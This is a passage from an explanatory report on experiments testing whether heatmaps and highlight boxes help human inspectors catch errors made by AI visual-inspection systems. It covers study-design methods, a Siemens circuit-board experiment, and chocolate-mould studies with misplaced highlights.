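### Assigning people to conditions

A between-subject study assigns each person to one condition. This is simple, but inspectors differ a good deal in skill, and with 20 people per group, chance may put most of the best ones in the same group. A within-subject study has each person work in every condition, so it can compare each person's results across conditions. This takes far fewer people, which matters when the participants are specialists. Kraft and colleagues had only eight professional sleep scorers, who each worked without AI, with AI but no explanations, and with AI and explanations.

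The weakness of within-subject studies is that people carry what they learn in one condition into the next. An inspector who has used heatmaps for half an hour may have learned where boards tend to fail and which components the AI often gets wrong, and will still know this when working without heatmaps. The heatmaps' effect then looks smaller than it is. For this reason, *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people interpret explanations, gave each type of explanation to a different group.

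Studies that test each person both with and without explanations usually counterbalance the order, so that half the participants start with the explanation and half without it. In the chocolate-inspection study by Müller and colleagues, the two halves also swapped materials, so each image appeared with a box for some people and without one for others. Counterbalancing evens out practice and fatigue, but it can't remove learning that carries over in only one direction, such as when people learn something from heatmaps that they wouldn't learn by working without them. A difference in results between the two orders is a sign of this. Researchers can then analyze only the first half of the session, which amounts to a between-subject study with half the data.

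Researchers should mix correct and incorrect AI outputs within each participant's session, however they assign explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did this in a fact-checking task. Each participant saw one type of explanation, or none, but received both correct and incorrect advice.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, the main outcome and the rules for excluding participants before collecting data. It is especially useful here because researchers can measure so many outcomes. A researcher who tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level has a 23 percent chance of at least one "significant" result even if the explanation has no effect. For error catching, the main outcome should be the correct override rate, measured separately for misses and false alarms.

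Exclusion rules matter too, because they can remove different kinds of people from each group. In the Siemens experiment, the time limit excluded five workers who didn't have heatmaps but only one who did. Senoner and colleagues had preregistered the rule, and they also reported results that included the excluded workers, so readers can check how much the exclusions changed the findings.

### How many AI errors a study needs

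An AI good enough to install is rarely wrong, and only its errors count towards the correct override rate. Suppose workers without an explanation overrule 80 percent of AI errors, and researchers want to detect a rise to 90 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive in a two-sided test, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the study's power). The number of decisions on AI errors that each group needs is:

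n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.9 and p̄ is their average, while 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the chosen risk and power. The result is about 199 decisions per group. Detecting a smaller rise, from 80 to 85 percent, takes about 906 per group.

The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but a careful inspector will catch most errors and a careless one few. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are. It is 0 if knowing who made a decision doesn't help to predict it, and 1 if each person catches either every error or none. The required number of decisions grows by this factor:

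1 + (errors per worker − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 10 errors per worker and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 378 decisions, or 38 workers. The table shows how these figures change with the number of errors each worker sees. It also shows how many items each worker must judge if the AI errs on 2.5 percent of them, roughly the rate in the Siemens experiment.

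| AI errors per worker | Decisions on errors per group | Workers per group | Items per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 279 | 56 | 200 |
| 10 | 378 | 38 | 400 |
| 20 | 577 | 29 | 800 |
| 40 | 975 | 25 | 1,600 |

Including more errors per worker reduces the number of workers needed, but with diminishing returns. At this correlation, a study needs at least about 20 workers per group, however many errors it includes. Treating 1,000 decisions by three people as 1,000 independent observations makes chance findings look certain.

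A within-subject study needs far fewer workers because stable differences between them cancel out. With 10 AI errors in each condition, about 18 workers in total would be enough, compared with 76 for two separate groups. The estimate of 18 assumes that the explanation helps everyone equally and that nothing carries over between conditions, so a cautious researcher would recruit more.

If every worker sees the same 10 errors, the results may reflect those 10 images more than the explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' invented apartment with three bathrooms showed how much results can depend on one case. It is better to draw the errors each worker sees from a larger pool and to include differences between items in the analysis.

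Few researchers seem to calculate how many participants they need. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 papers with user studies of explanations and found that 88 percent gave no reason for their sample size. A study with too few participants usually finds "no significant difference", which readers may mistake for evidence that the explanation makes no difference.

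### Real errors and planted errors

At about 10 seconds per item, judging 400 items takes a little over an hour, which is feasible. But if only two in five of the AI's errors are misses, participants need to judge 1,000 items to see 10 misses, which takes almost three hours. If the AI errs on one item in 1,000, seeing 10 errors of any kind takes about 28 hours. Researchers can shorten this by planting errors, or deliberately including more than the AI would make in normal use. There are at least three ways to do this.

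Researchers can collect real errors in advance by having the AI score archived images, which doesn't take up anyone's time. At an error rate of 2.5 percent, 4,000 images yield about 100 errors to choose from. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly selected puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four in every condition that included it. With this approach, the errors and explanations are real, and only their frequency is artificial. It seems the best default for a plant that wants to test its own system.

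If the archive contains too few errors, researchers can cause some by dimming the lights or putting dust on the lens. The AI's errors and explanations are still real, but these errors may not be the most common ones on the line.

The third way is to invent the outputs. Müller and colleagues wrote the AI's verdicts and placed the boxes by hand because they wanted fixed numbers of misses, false alarms and misplaced highlights, and real systems are too unpredictable to provide them. Each block of 90 images had nine of each. Invented outputs work well for studying how a misplaced highlight affects people, but they are poorly suited to testing whether a particular product helps, because the result depends on how the researchers imagine its failures. People will catch more errors if the researchers give wrong verdicts absurd heatmaps than if they give them plausible ones.

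All three methods make errors more frequent, which makes the study less realistic. Participants who find the AI wrong on every third item soon learn to doubt it, whereas operators who have seen it be right for weeks may stop checking. Planted errors therefore probably make people seem better at oversight than they would be at work. If so, people should overrule both wrong and right outputs more often as the session goes on, which would lower c and leave d' about the same.

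Even if frequent errors affect both groups equally, the comparison may not show the explanation's effect in ordinary work, because that effect may depend on how often the AI errs. If heatmaps make people complacent only after a long run of correct verdicts, a study with an error every few minutes will never show it. A plant could get a more realistic estimate by inserting a handful of errors per worker over several weeks of ordinary work. It would have to ensure that these errors don't let defective products leave the factory, for example by using archived images. It would also have to tell workers that some items are tests, which may make them more alert.

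### The base rate of faults

Faults are also rarer on most production lines than in experiments. Two thirds of the moulds in the chocolate study were faulty, as were 14 percent of the boards in the Siemens experiment, which was still more than the workers would normally see. Senoner and colleagues argue that the higher fault rate probably had little impact on their findings, since both groups saw the same images. The comparison between the groups is therefore fair, but the effect may not be as large on a production line.

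The base rate of faults changes the inspector's task, so an explanation that helps at one base rate may be useless at another. Suppose an AI flags 93 percent of faulty items and 2 percent of sound ones. If 14 percent of items are faulty, 88 percent of its flags are correct and more than a third of its errors are misses, so inspectors mostly confirm flags. If 0.5 percent are faulty, only 19 percent of its flags are correct and less than 2 percent of its errors are misses, so inspectors mostly clear false alarms.

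Amarasinghe and colleagues give an example of how much a study's design can matter. In an earlier experiment, three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases, half of them fraudulent, and made more accurate decisions when they saw explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues had the same analysts review new purchases, with fraud at its true rate of 15 percent. They also let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as in their normal work, and measured lost revenue instead of accuracy. They found no evidence that the explanations helped. Because they changed several things at once, it's unclear how much the base rate contributed, and three analysts are too few to settle the matter. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust findings from artificially balanced data.

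The fraud analysts also saw only some of the merchant's purchases. The system automatically approved low-risk purchases and rejected high-risk ones, and mostly sent analysts the cases in between. If a factory sorts its products the same way, a study should use the items that would reach an inspector. These items will be harder to judge than average, and the AI will be wrong about them more often.

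### Participants

An explanation may fail to help online workers because they lack the knowledge to use it, or it may help them by telling them something that an experienced inspector already knows. Müller found that at least 62 percent of the heatmap studies used laypeople and about 9 percent used experts in the task. Only one of the 68 studies looked at whether the effect depended on this expertise.

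Laypeople are reasonable participants when a short introduction can teach them the whole task. Müller and colleagues recruited participants from a university pool, which seems fine for chocolate moulds because any visible deviation from a perfect bar is a fault. Using laypeople would be much less convincing for a drifting pressure signal, because interpreting it correctly depends on knowing the plant.

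The actual workforce is the best choice, but it is small. Senoner and colleagues tested an entire factory shift of 56 people, fewer than the 76 in the two-group example above. Online workers are plentiful, but only 430 of the 861 who started the online version remained in the analysis. The others quit, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or met another exclusion rule. If these losses differ between conditions, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

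Conclusions should extend only to people like those who took part. Peters and Carman found that 68 percent of papers drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general, and that papers with broader conclusions did not tend to have larger samples. For example, a finding that heatmaps helped 24 electronics workers detect missing components does not by itself show that explanations help people detect errors.

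### Time limits, incentives and length of exposure

A time limit can create or hide the benefit of an explanation. A correct highlight may be the only way to find a small scratch when people have two seconds per image, but everyone will find it without help in two minutes. The chocolate study allowed five seconds per mould, and the Siemens experiment allowed 35 minutes for 200 boards, in line with conditions at the factory. The obvious choice is the pace of the real line. Researchers should also report how many decisions reached the time limit in each condition, because reading an explanation takes time.

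Payment can affect how readily people reject a part. Senoner and colleagues offered their online workers a bonus for correctly labelled defects, which gives people a reason to inspect carefully but could also encourage them to reject boards they are unsure about. The factory workers received only their normal pay. Ideally, a bonus would reflect the costs of both shipping defective parts and scrapping good ones. Rewards can also influence whether people use an explanation. *WebXAII* (2025) describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which participants chose whether to see explanations, and their choice affected both how difficult the task was and their reward for correct answers.

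The study also needs to control when participants get feedback. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* gave participants feedback during training but not during the test, which lets people get to know the AI without learning from every test item. Inspectors on a production line may hear about a missed defect weeks later, or never, so immediate feedback throughout a study would probably make them better at spotting the AI's errors than they would be at work.

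Long experience with a system is the hardest thing to reproduce in a study. The chocolate experiment took about an hour, which is too short for people to become skilled at reading explanations or bored with them. A new display may also get more attention in its first hour than it does later. Longer studies can report override rates separately for the first and last days, which would show whether a benefit grows with practice or fades.

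## Circuit-board inspection with heatmaps at a Siemens factory

An experiment by Senoner and colleagues at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, provides some of the strongest evidence that explanations help industrial workers catch AI errors. They ran it in the summer of 2021 and published it in December 2024. The participants were factory workers, the AI's mistakes were real, and the two groups differed only in whether they saw a heatmap. Workers with heatmaps did much better and caught more of the AI's errors, but most of their advantage came from overruling the AI less often when it was right.

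### The task

Each worker judged 200 photographs of printed circuit boards in random order. There were four types of board, with 43 faultless and 7 defective examples of each, or 28 defective boards in all. The defects included wrong components and components mounted the wrong way round. The interface copied Siemens's own inspection interface, including a reference photograph of a faultless board. Workers could change their judgement of a board until they moved on to the next one.

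Everyone also saw the AI's quality score. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a higher chance of a defect. They also said that the AI could make mistakes, but did not say how often.

The final sample was 48 people, of whom 22 saw only the score and 26 saw the score and a heatmap. They were production employees, quality engineers and team leaders, with 13.8 years of work experience on average. They knew the products well but had little experience with AI at work.

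### The score and the heatmap

The AI was simpler than the term "black box" suggests. Senoner and colleagues explain in their supplement that it compared each new photograph with photographs of faultless boards, using a separate set of 200 (50 of each type). It used the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images are, which runs from 0 to 1. The researchers rescaled the result to a quality score from 0 to 100. If the cutoff is 90, any board that scores below 90 counts as flagged.

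This approach needs no examples of defects, so it can detect new kinds. But it measures only how much a board differs from normal ones, so dust or an odd reflection can lower the score of a board with no defects.

The heatmap showed the result of the same kind of comparison at each point of the image. Areas that differed a lot from a faultless board appeared in yellow, orange or red, and matching areas in blue. The researchers laid the semi-transparent heatmap over the photograph.

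### Results

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defect detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct override rate | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the defect detection rate by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4). Results also varied less between workers with heatmaps, which matters to managers worried about their weakest inspectors.

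Workers with and without heatmaps did not differ significantly in speed. However, this comparison leaves out six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had no heatmaps, so it may miss a small time saving.

In a questionnaire afterwards, workers with heatmaps agreed only slightly more that they could trust the AI than workers who had seen only a score (5.04 against 4.86 on a seven-point scale), although the two groups' behaviour differed far more. The score-only group also gave the AI 4.59 out of 7 for providing "clear explanations for its outputs", even though a score was all they had seen. Both results are reasons to be wary of ratings.

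### Where the gain came from

Each worker saw 195 correct AI outputs and 5 wrong ones. The AI detected 92.9 percent of the 28 defects, which is 26, so it missed 2. Its balanced accuracy of 95.6 percent implies that it passed 169 of the 172 defect-free boards and raised 3 false alarms. The supplement confirms the 2 misses and 3 false alarms.

Multiplying these counts by the published rates gives the average number of mistakes per worker:

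| Mistakes per worker | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI outputs overruled (of 195) | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Wrong AI outputs accepted (of 5) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 13.4 | 2.9 |

On average, each worker with heatmaps overruled about 10 fewer correct AI outputs and missed about half an AI error fewer than a worker without them. Roughly 95 percent of the improvement in overall accuracy therefore came from following the AI when it was right. Senoner and colleagues report that workers without heatmaps were 3.6 times more likely to overrule a correct output. Their rate was 6.5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for workers with heatmaps, which is 4.6 times as high, or an increase of 3.6 times the lower rate.

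Most of the drop in mistakes came from workers rejecting fewer sound boards. Workers without heatmaps rejected about 8 sound boards and approved about 5 defective ones on average, while those with heatmaps rejected fewer than 1 sound board and approved about 2 defective ones. A plausible reason is that an almost entirely blue image reassured workers who would otherwise have worried about a harmless irregularity.

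The extra defects workers found with heatmaps were also mostly ones the AI had already flagged. Workers without heatmaps approved 5 defective boards on average but accepted only 0.7 wrong AI outputs of any kind, so the AI must have flagged at least 4 of those 5 boards with a score below 90. The workers were shown a warning, presumably couldn't find anything wrong, and approved the board anyway. By the same reasoning, the AI had correctly flagged at least three quarters of the roughly 3 extra defects each worker caught with heatmaps.

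Workers with heatmaps also overruled more of the wrong outputs, so the heatmaps didn't only make people more compliant. In signal detection terms, d' (the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones) rose from about 2.6 to 4.1, while c (the reluctance to overrule) hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.17. In the used-car experiment, by contrast, c changed clearly and d' hardly changed.

The higher correct override rate accounts for about half of the rise in d' but only 5 percent of the mistakes avoided. This is because d' gives the two override rates equal weight, whereas accuracy weights them by how many outputs were right and wrong. The estimate is therefore sensitive to a handful of decisions, but if workers with heatmaps had let through twice as many errors, their d' would still have been about 3.7.

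### Compared with the AI alone

Workers who saw only the score had a balanced accuracy 7 points below the AI's. With heatmaps, 19 of the 26 workers did better than the AI.

As a group, though, the workers with heatmaps found no more defects than the AI did. They caught nearly all the defects it missed, but they also approved almost 2 of the 26 defective boards it had correctly flagged, which cancelled out the gain. They improved on the AI only by scrapping about 2 fewer sound boards per 200.

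The inspector may be worth keeping despite these figures, because the AI won't always work this well. If a dirty lens made 20 of 200 outputs wrong, a plant that relied on the AI alone would act on all 20 errors. At the override rates in the experiment, workers without heatmaps would let through about 3 of them and workers with heatmaps fewer than 1. Those rates may not hold for a different set of errors, but oversight is worth paying for in situations like this, and an average over 200 mostly easy boards is a poor measure of its value there.

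### How firm the error-catching result is

The published override rates correspond exactly to 95 errors caught out of 110 without heatmaps and 126 out of 130 with them. The evidence that heatmaps help people catch errors is therefore based on 15 missed errors without heatmaps and 4 with them. The published test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 19 percentage points for the difference in override rates. An effect of zero is unlikely, but a very small one is possible.

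That interval allows for differences between workers but not between boards, and all the workers saw the same five AI errors. If workers without heatmaps had caught errors at the same rate as those with heatmaps, they would have missed about 3 instead of 15. If half of them misjudged a single confusing board, that would explain nearly all of the roughly 12 extra misses.

Senoner and colleagues also don't report misses and false alarms separately, but the totals allow some estimates. The 26 workers with heatmaps faced a total of 52 misses and let through only 4 errors of any kind, so they caught at least 92 percent of the misses. For workers without heatmaps, the figure could be between 66 and 100 percent. Heatmaps may therefore have helped workers catch many more misses or not helped at all, but they can't have made workers much worse at catching them.

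Workers with heatmaps may have done so well on defects the AI missed because a heatmap can show a defect that barely changes the score. The score sums up the whole photograph, so a small defect could leave it above 90 and still appear as a bright spot on the heatmap. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't show the heatmaps for the two missed boards. The researchers offer their data on request, and a table of decisions on each of the five boards would answer several of these questions.

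The preregistration supports this comparison less than the main result, because none of its four hypotheses concerned overruling wrong outputs. They were that heatmaps would improve performance over working unaided, improve it over the score alone, reduce variation between workers and lead people to follow more correct outputs. This comparison is therefore exploratory, although it is an obvious one to make and the paper's introduction predicts the result.

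The tests of the override rates were one-sided, checking only for an improvement, which halves the p-value when the result goes in the predicted direction. Doubling the published values gives 0.014 for wrong outputs and 0.022 for right ones, so both differences would also be significant in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The p-values for balanced accuracy and defect detection appear to be two-sided, judging from the published test statistics.

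### Exclusions

The researchers excluded 8 of the 56 workers. Six ran out of time, one worker without heatmaps approved every board, and one worker with heatmaps scored more than three standard deviations below the heatmap group's average.

The rule that excluded the eighth worker is somewhat suspect, even though it was preregistered, because it depends on the outcome the study measured. It is also stricter for the group with more uniform results, which here was the heatmap group. The supplement by Senoner and colleagues gives results with and without each exclusion, and these imply that the worker rejected only 8 of the 28 defective boards. When this worker is included and the other exclusions are kept, the gain in defect detection falls from 11.0 to 8.6 points and is no longer significant.

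The gain in balanced accuracy is more robust. It stays between 6.3 and 8.1 points and remains significant under every combination of exclusions. With all 56 workers included, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 8.1 points and defect detection by 11.6. The exclusions therefore didn't create the main result, but they did leave out a worker whom the heatmaps apparently helped very little.

### From one session to ordinary work

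On an ordinary production line, fewer than 14 percent of boards would be defective. If the share were 0.5 percent and people judged sound and defective boards as well as they did in the experiment, inspectors without heatmaps would scrap about 480 sound boards out of 10,000 inspected and miss 9 defective ones. Inspectors with heatmaps would scrap about 40 sound boards and miss 3 or 4 defective ones. Nearly all of the benefit would then come from scrapping fewer sound boards.

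Even that benefit is uncertain, because inspectors who rarely see a defect are probably less inclined to reject boards than people in an experiment, who expect to find defects.

The workers were also new to this AI and didn't know how accurate it was. At about five seconds per board, most probably spent less than half an hour with it. Even without heatmaps, someone who had used the score for a month might have learned that boards above 90 are almost always fine and stopped rejecting them. Telling workers in the instructions that the AI was right on 97.5 percent of boards might have had a similar effect. Most of the gain from heatmaps came from less needless overruling, so a fair test would include a group that gets the score and is told the AI's accuracy. That group might catch fewer errors, and then the heatmap would have a clearer advantage for oversight than for accuracy.

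All of these results come from one shift in one factory, where boards of the same type always have the same layout. This makes it easy for software to mark differences. It would be much harder with castings or textiles, where even items without defects differ from one another.

Siemens funded one of the researchers, though according to the paper, funders had no control over the work. Julian Senoner, the first author, now heads EthonAI, a company that sells AI for manufacturing.

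### The online version with non-experts

Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with American online workers, using the same 200 images and the same AI. Balanced accuracy was 6.3 points higher among the 137 people with heatmaps than among the 151 with only the score. People with heatmaps detected 77.7 percent of defects, compared with 66.4 percent for those with only the score and 53.6 percent for those who worked unaided.

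The online version gives stronger evidence about error catching in that its rates for overruling wrong outputs rest on about 1,400 decisions instead of 240. The online workers overruled 65.8 percent of wrong outputs without heatmaps and 79.1 percent with them. They also followed more of the correct outputs with heatmaps (95.2 percent, up from 92.9), and their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones (d') rose from about 1.9 to 2.5. But they judged the same five AI errors as the factory workers, so this version can't show whether heatmaps help with other errors.

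On average, heatmaps prevented between 4 and 5 needless overrulings of the AI and about two thirds of an uncaught AI error per online worker. Catching AI errors therefore made up about 13 percent of the improvement, compared with 5 percent in the factory. The online workers also improved more at finding defects than at avoiding the rejection of good boards, the reverse of the pattern at Siemens.

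Heatmaps made these people more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI. Their balanced accuracy was 87.6 percent, 8 points below what they would have achieved by accepting every AI output. In particular, they still approved many defective boards that the AI had flagged and the heatmap had presumably marked.

As of December 2026, no other team seems to have published a replication with factory workers. In 2026, Truss and colleagues, who include one of the original researchers, reused a heatmap from the study but asked people only how well they understood and trusted the AI. A replication would be especially welcome because the Siemens result is better than the literature would suggest. In her review of heatmap studies, Müller found that benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI, and inspectors have to judge the image.

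### Location marker or insight into the AI

One objection to the Siemens experiment is that the heatmap may have helped workers by showing them where to look, without helping them understand how the AI reached its verdict. The experiment would then be evidence that pointing out suspected defects helps, which is a useful idea but much older than explainable AI.

The AI's design supports this objection. The score measured how much a photograph differed from photographs of faultless boards, and the heatmap showed where it differed. Workers already made the same comparison by eye, using the reference photograph. A tool that highlighted differences from the reference, with no score or verdict, might have helped them as much.

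The results also fit the objection. Most of the extra defects that workers caught were on boards with a low score, which already warned them of a possible defect but didn't show where it was. If the heatmap worked mainly by letting experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge, people with years of experience should have gained clearly more than the online workers, who knew little or nothing about circuit boards. The experts gained only 1.4 percentage points more, which is well within the margin of error.

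Senoner and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by treating the heatmap as a decision aid. They argue that it added no information from the AI but made the existing information more accessible to the worker, and that companies care about how well people do the job. *Augmented intelligence* (Senoner and Feuerriegel, 2023), written for a general audience, presents explanations mainly as a remedy for "algorithm aversion", people's reluctance to follow a machine whose workings they can't see. That fits the breakdown above fairly well, since the workers mainly stopped overruling correct outputs.

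The claim that a heatmap adds no information is true only in a narrow sense, since the heatmap shows which of a hundred components looks odd, which a score of 60 can't do. But the paper's practical position seems right for this task. A worker who looks at the bright patch, sees only dust and approves the board has checked the AI's output and caught a false alarm, and the factory doesn't need that worker to be able to describe the algorithm.

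The distinction matters more when applying the result elsewhere. Pointing to a place helps when a person can identify the problem by looking there, as with a missing component, but it helps less when the place is obvious and the meaning isn't. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) criticise heatmaps in industrial inspection because knowing where an anomaly is may not be enough to understand what is wrong. A highlighted connector could be the wrong part, sit at an angle or have a cracked housing. In the study by Truss and colleagues, a language model similarly described the circuit-board heatmap as a "visual pointer" that showed neither the cause nor the type of defect.

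Stropeni and colleagues built a system that adds named features to the heatmap, such as a hole or an uneven tone, and bases its judgment largely on them. They showed 32 people product images with explanations from this system or from one of two rivals based on language models. The participants judged whether the AI was right and whether the explanation had helped. The researchers counted an explanation as effective if people found it at least partly helpful and judged the AI correctly, and as misleading if they found it helpful and judged the AI wrongly. The new system's explanations were effective in 73.5 percent of responses and misleading in 3.1 percent. For the better of the two rivals, the figures were 60.7 and 11.7 percent.

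Those are good measures, much closer to measuring whether people catch errors than a rating of trust is. The study didn't include a group that saw only the heatmap, so it can't show whether naming the features helps beyond marking the location. The three systems also made different predictions, some of which may have been easier to judge regardless of the explanation.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by giving every worker the same score and varying what is shown with it. One group would see the AI's heatmap, and another would see a separate program's marks on any difference from the reference photograph, regardless of what the AI relied on. A third would see heatmaps in random places. If the first two groups caught equally many errors and both beat the third, location alone would explain the benefit. The test should use an AI that can reach the right verdict for a bad reason,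 such as a classifier that has learned to associate defects with a smudge on the camera, because with the similarity score used at Siemens, the AI's reasons and the location of the difference are almost the same.

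## Chocolate inspection when the explanation points to the wrong place

At Siemens, the score and the heatmap came from the same comparison of photographs, so they were unlikely to conflict. Many other systems compute the explanation separately, so the highlights can be misplaced. Müller and colleagues tested how people deal with misplaced highlights in two experiments on chocolate moulds. Well-placed highlights greatly improved people's performance and misplaced ones seriously worsened it, but neither experiment found that highlights helped people catch the AI's errors.

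### Visual cues before explainable AI

Software marked suspicious places in images long before anyone called the marks explanations. Psychologists distinguish indirect cues, which tell people that an image contains a target, from direct cues, which also show where it is. An AI's verdict is an indirect cue, and a heatmap or box is a direct one. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance* (Goh, 2005) compared the two kinds of cue in luggage screening, using aids of different reliability.

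Müller and colleagues also cite studies outside radiology that found attentional tunnelling, in which people overlook targets that a cue doesn't mark. These studies covered luggage screening, endoscopic surgery and the monitoring of terrain for military targets. In terrain monitoring, observers can also easily mistake a tree for a person, so a cue that wrongly marks a tree can persuade them to report a target that isn't there.

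Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found that readers who saw the output of a program that marks possible tumours detected fewer of the cancers, on average, than readers who didn't. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the program's output, and another 19 judged the same sets without it. The gap was widest for cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly, which suggests that readers would have found some of those cancers without its output. The result doesn't show that the program does harm in ordinary screening, because the researchers deliberately chose many cancers that it got wrong.

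People can make poor use of a verdict that comes without marks on the image. In *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance*, people searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, aided by a text message that was right 93 percent of the time. Of the statistical models the researchers considered, the one that assumed the poorest use of the aid came closest to what people did. A box lets people check a correct verdict at a glance, which should stop them from contradicting it.

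Cues also help some people more than others. Müller and colleagues cite luggage studies in which cues helped less experienced screeners most. In one mammography study, cues improved weaker readers' decisions but worsened those of the strongest readers.

### The chocolate task

The experiments are part of a research project with a chocolate factory in Peine, Germany. According to TU Dresden's *Neues Forschungsprojekt* (2021), chocolate production creates several thousand unsellable bars a day, and spotting them is often extremely tiring work. Each of the two experiments had 30 participants, who came from the university's participant pool rather than the factory, and nobody took part in both.

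Each trial began with the AI's verdict on the next mould, "faulty" or "okay", shown for 1.5 seconds. Participants then saw the mould, which held 81 bars, and had five seconds to decide for themselves whether it was faulty. A faulty mould had one small defect on one bar. Everyone completed one block of trials with only the verdict and another in which a red box also marked the supposed defect whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the verdicts or boxes were.

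The researchers scripted every verdict and box to produce five outcomes:

| Outcome | AI's verdict | Box | Share of moulds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Faulty (right) | On the fault | 47% |
| Misplaced highlight | Faulty (right) | On a sound bar, with the fault elsewhere | 10% |
| Miss | Okay (wrong) | None | 10% |
| Correct rejection | Okay (right) | None | 23% |
| False alarm | Faulty (wrong) | On a sound bar, with no fault anywhere | 10% |

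Müller and colleagues describe this system as 70 percent reliable, counting misplaced highlights as failures. Its verdict was correct for 80 percent of the moulds.

The first experiment used six kinds of fault that varied widely in difficulty. Participants made mistakes on about 4 percent of the moulds with air bubbles and 45 percent of those with fractures. They also did three blocks without any AI, which may have got them used to searching for themselves. The second experiment removed both problems by using only fractures and dropping the unaided blocks. It also showed 150 moulds per block instead of 90, and the researchers built the mould from copies of a single bar so that the lighting was the same everywhere. The second experiment is therefore the better test, while the first shows what happens when most faults are easier to see.

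### Error rates for each outcome

The table shows how often people made the wrong decision about the mould.

| Outcome | Experiment 2, verdict only | Experiment 2, with box | Experiment 1, verdict only | Experiment 1, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 32.7% | 1.9% | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| Misplaced highlight | 29.3% | 54.1% | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Miss | 43.1% | 50.9% | 23.3% | 25.9% |
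| Correct rejection | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| False alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% | 7.9% | 8.1% |

In both experiments, only the changes for correct detections and misplaced highlights were statistically significant. The verdict-only block had no boxes, so its "misplaced highlight" moulds looked just like correct detections. Müller and colleagues kept the two categories separate to compare matching moulds with and without boxes.

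Across all moulds in the second experiment, boxes cut the error rate from 24.3 to 12.5 percent and the average decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. The AI's verdicts were wrong 20 percent of the time, so people did worse than the AI when they saw no boxes and better when they did. In the first experiment, boxes cut the error rate from 14.3 to 8.7 percent. That experiment also included blocks without AI, and people who saw only the verdict did no better than people working unaided.

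These large gains came from moulds where the verdict and the box were both right. Per 150 moulds in the second experiment, people with boxes made about 22 fewer mistakes on these correct detections and about 4 more where the box was misplaced. The total number of mistakes on the other three outcomes changed by less than one. If all five outcomes had been equally common, the average error rate would have been practically the same with boxes (23.2 percent) as without (23.5 percent).

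In the second experiment, people overruled 57 percent of the AI's misses without boxes and 49 percent with them. They overruled 90 percent of its false alarms without boxes and 93 percent with them. Across both kinds of error, they overruled about 74 percent without boxes and 71 percent with them. The share of the AI's correct verdicts that people overruled fell much more, from about 24 percent without boxes to about 9 percent with them.

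In signal detection terms, d' (the ability to tell the AI's wrong outputs from its right ones) rose from about 1.4 to 1.9. People caught no more errors, but they recognised more of the correct verdicts, which was enough to raise d'. Their reluctance to overrule the AI, measured by c, also rose from about 0 to 0.4. Reporting only d' would suggest that the boxes improved oversight, so the override rates for wrong and correct verdicts are worth reporting as well.

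In *Explainable artificial intelligence for fault diagnosis*, their project description for the DFG, a German public research funder, the researchers predicted that explanations would make people faster when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong. Explanations did make people faster when the AI was right, but not more accurate when it was wrong.

Boxes had little room to improve how people handled false alarms, since people already dismissed nine in ten of them without a box. For misses, the published p-value implies that the 95 percent confidence interval runs at least from a decrease of 1 percentage point in mistakes to an increase of 17. The data are therefore compatible with boxes making no difference or making people considerably worse at catching misses, but not with a large benefit, which makes sense because the AI draws no box when it misses a fault.

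### Where people looked

Eye-tracking data show how a misplaced box led to mistakes. On the misplaced-highlight trials of the second experiment, people spent an average of 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when boxes were shown, compared with 2.6 seconds without them. They looked at the actual fault on 53.6 percent of these trials with boxes, compared with 74.9 percent without.

The share of trials on which people never looked at the fault therefore rose by about 21 percentage points, while mistakes rose by about 25. This suggests that people made mistakes mostly because they never looked at the fault. If they had looked at it but failed to recognise it, the share of trials on which they looked at it would have stayed the same. The first experiment shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with search time falling from 1.2 to 0.7 seconds and the share of trials with a look at the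 fault falling from 85.8 to 75.5 percent.

When the highlight was misplaced, people decided about as quickly with boxes (2.9 seconds) as without them (3.1 seconds), because they used the time they saved by searching less to look at the box. A plant that monitored only how long its inspectors spent on each mould would therefore not detect that they had stopped searching properly.

After false alarms, people cut their search of the mould from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds and still judged nearly all of them correctly. They probably reacted to an empty box the same way in both situations, deciding fairly soon that the AI was mistaken. That conclusion is right for a false alarm but wrong for a misplaced highlight.

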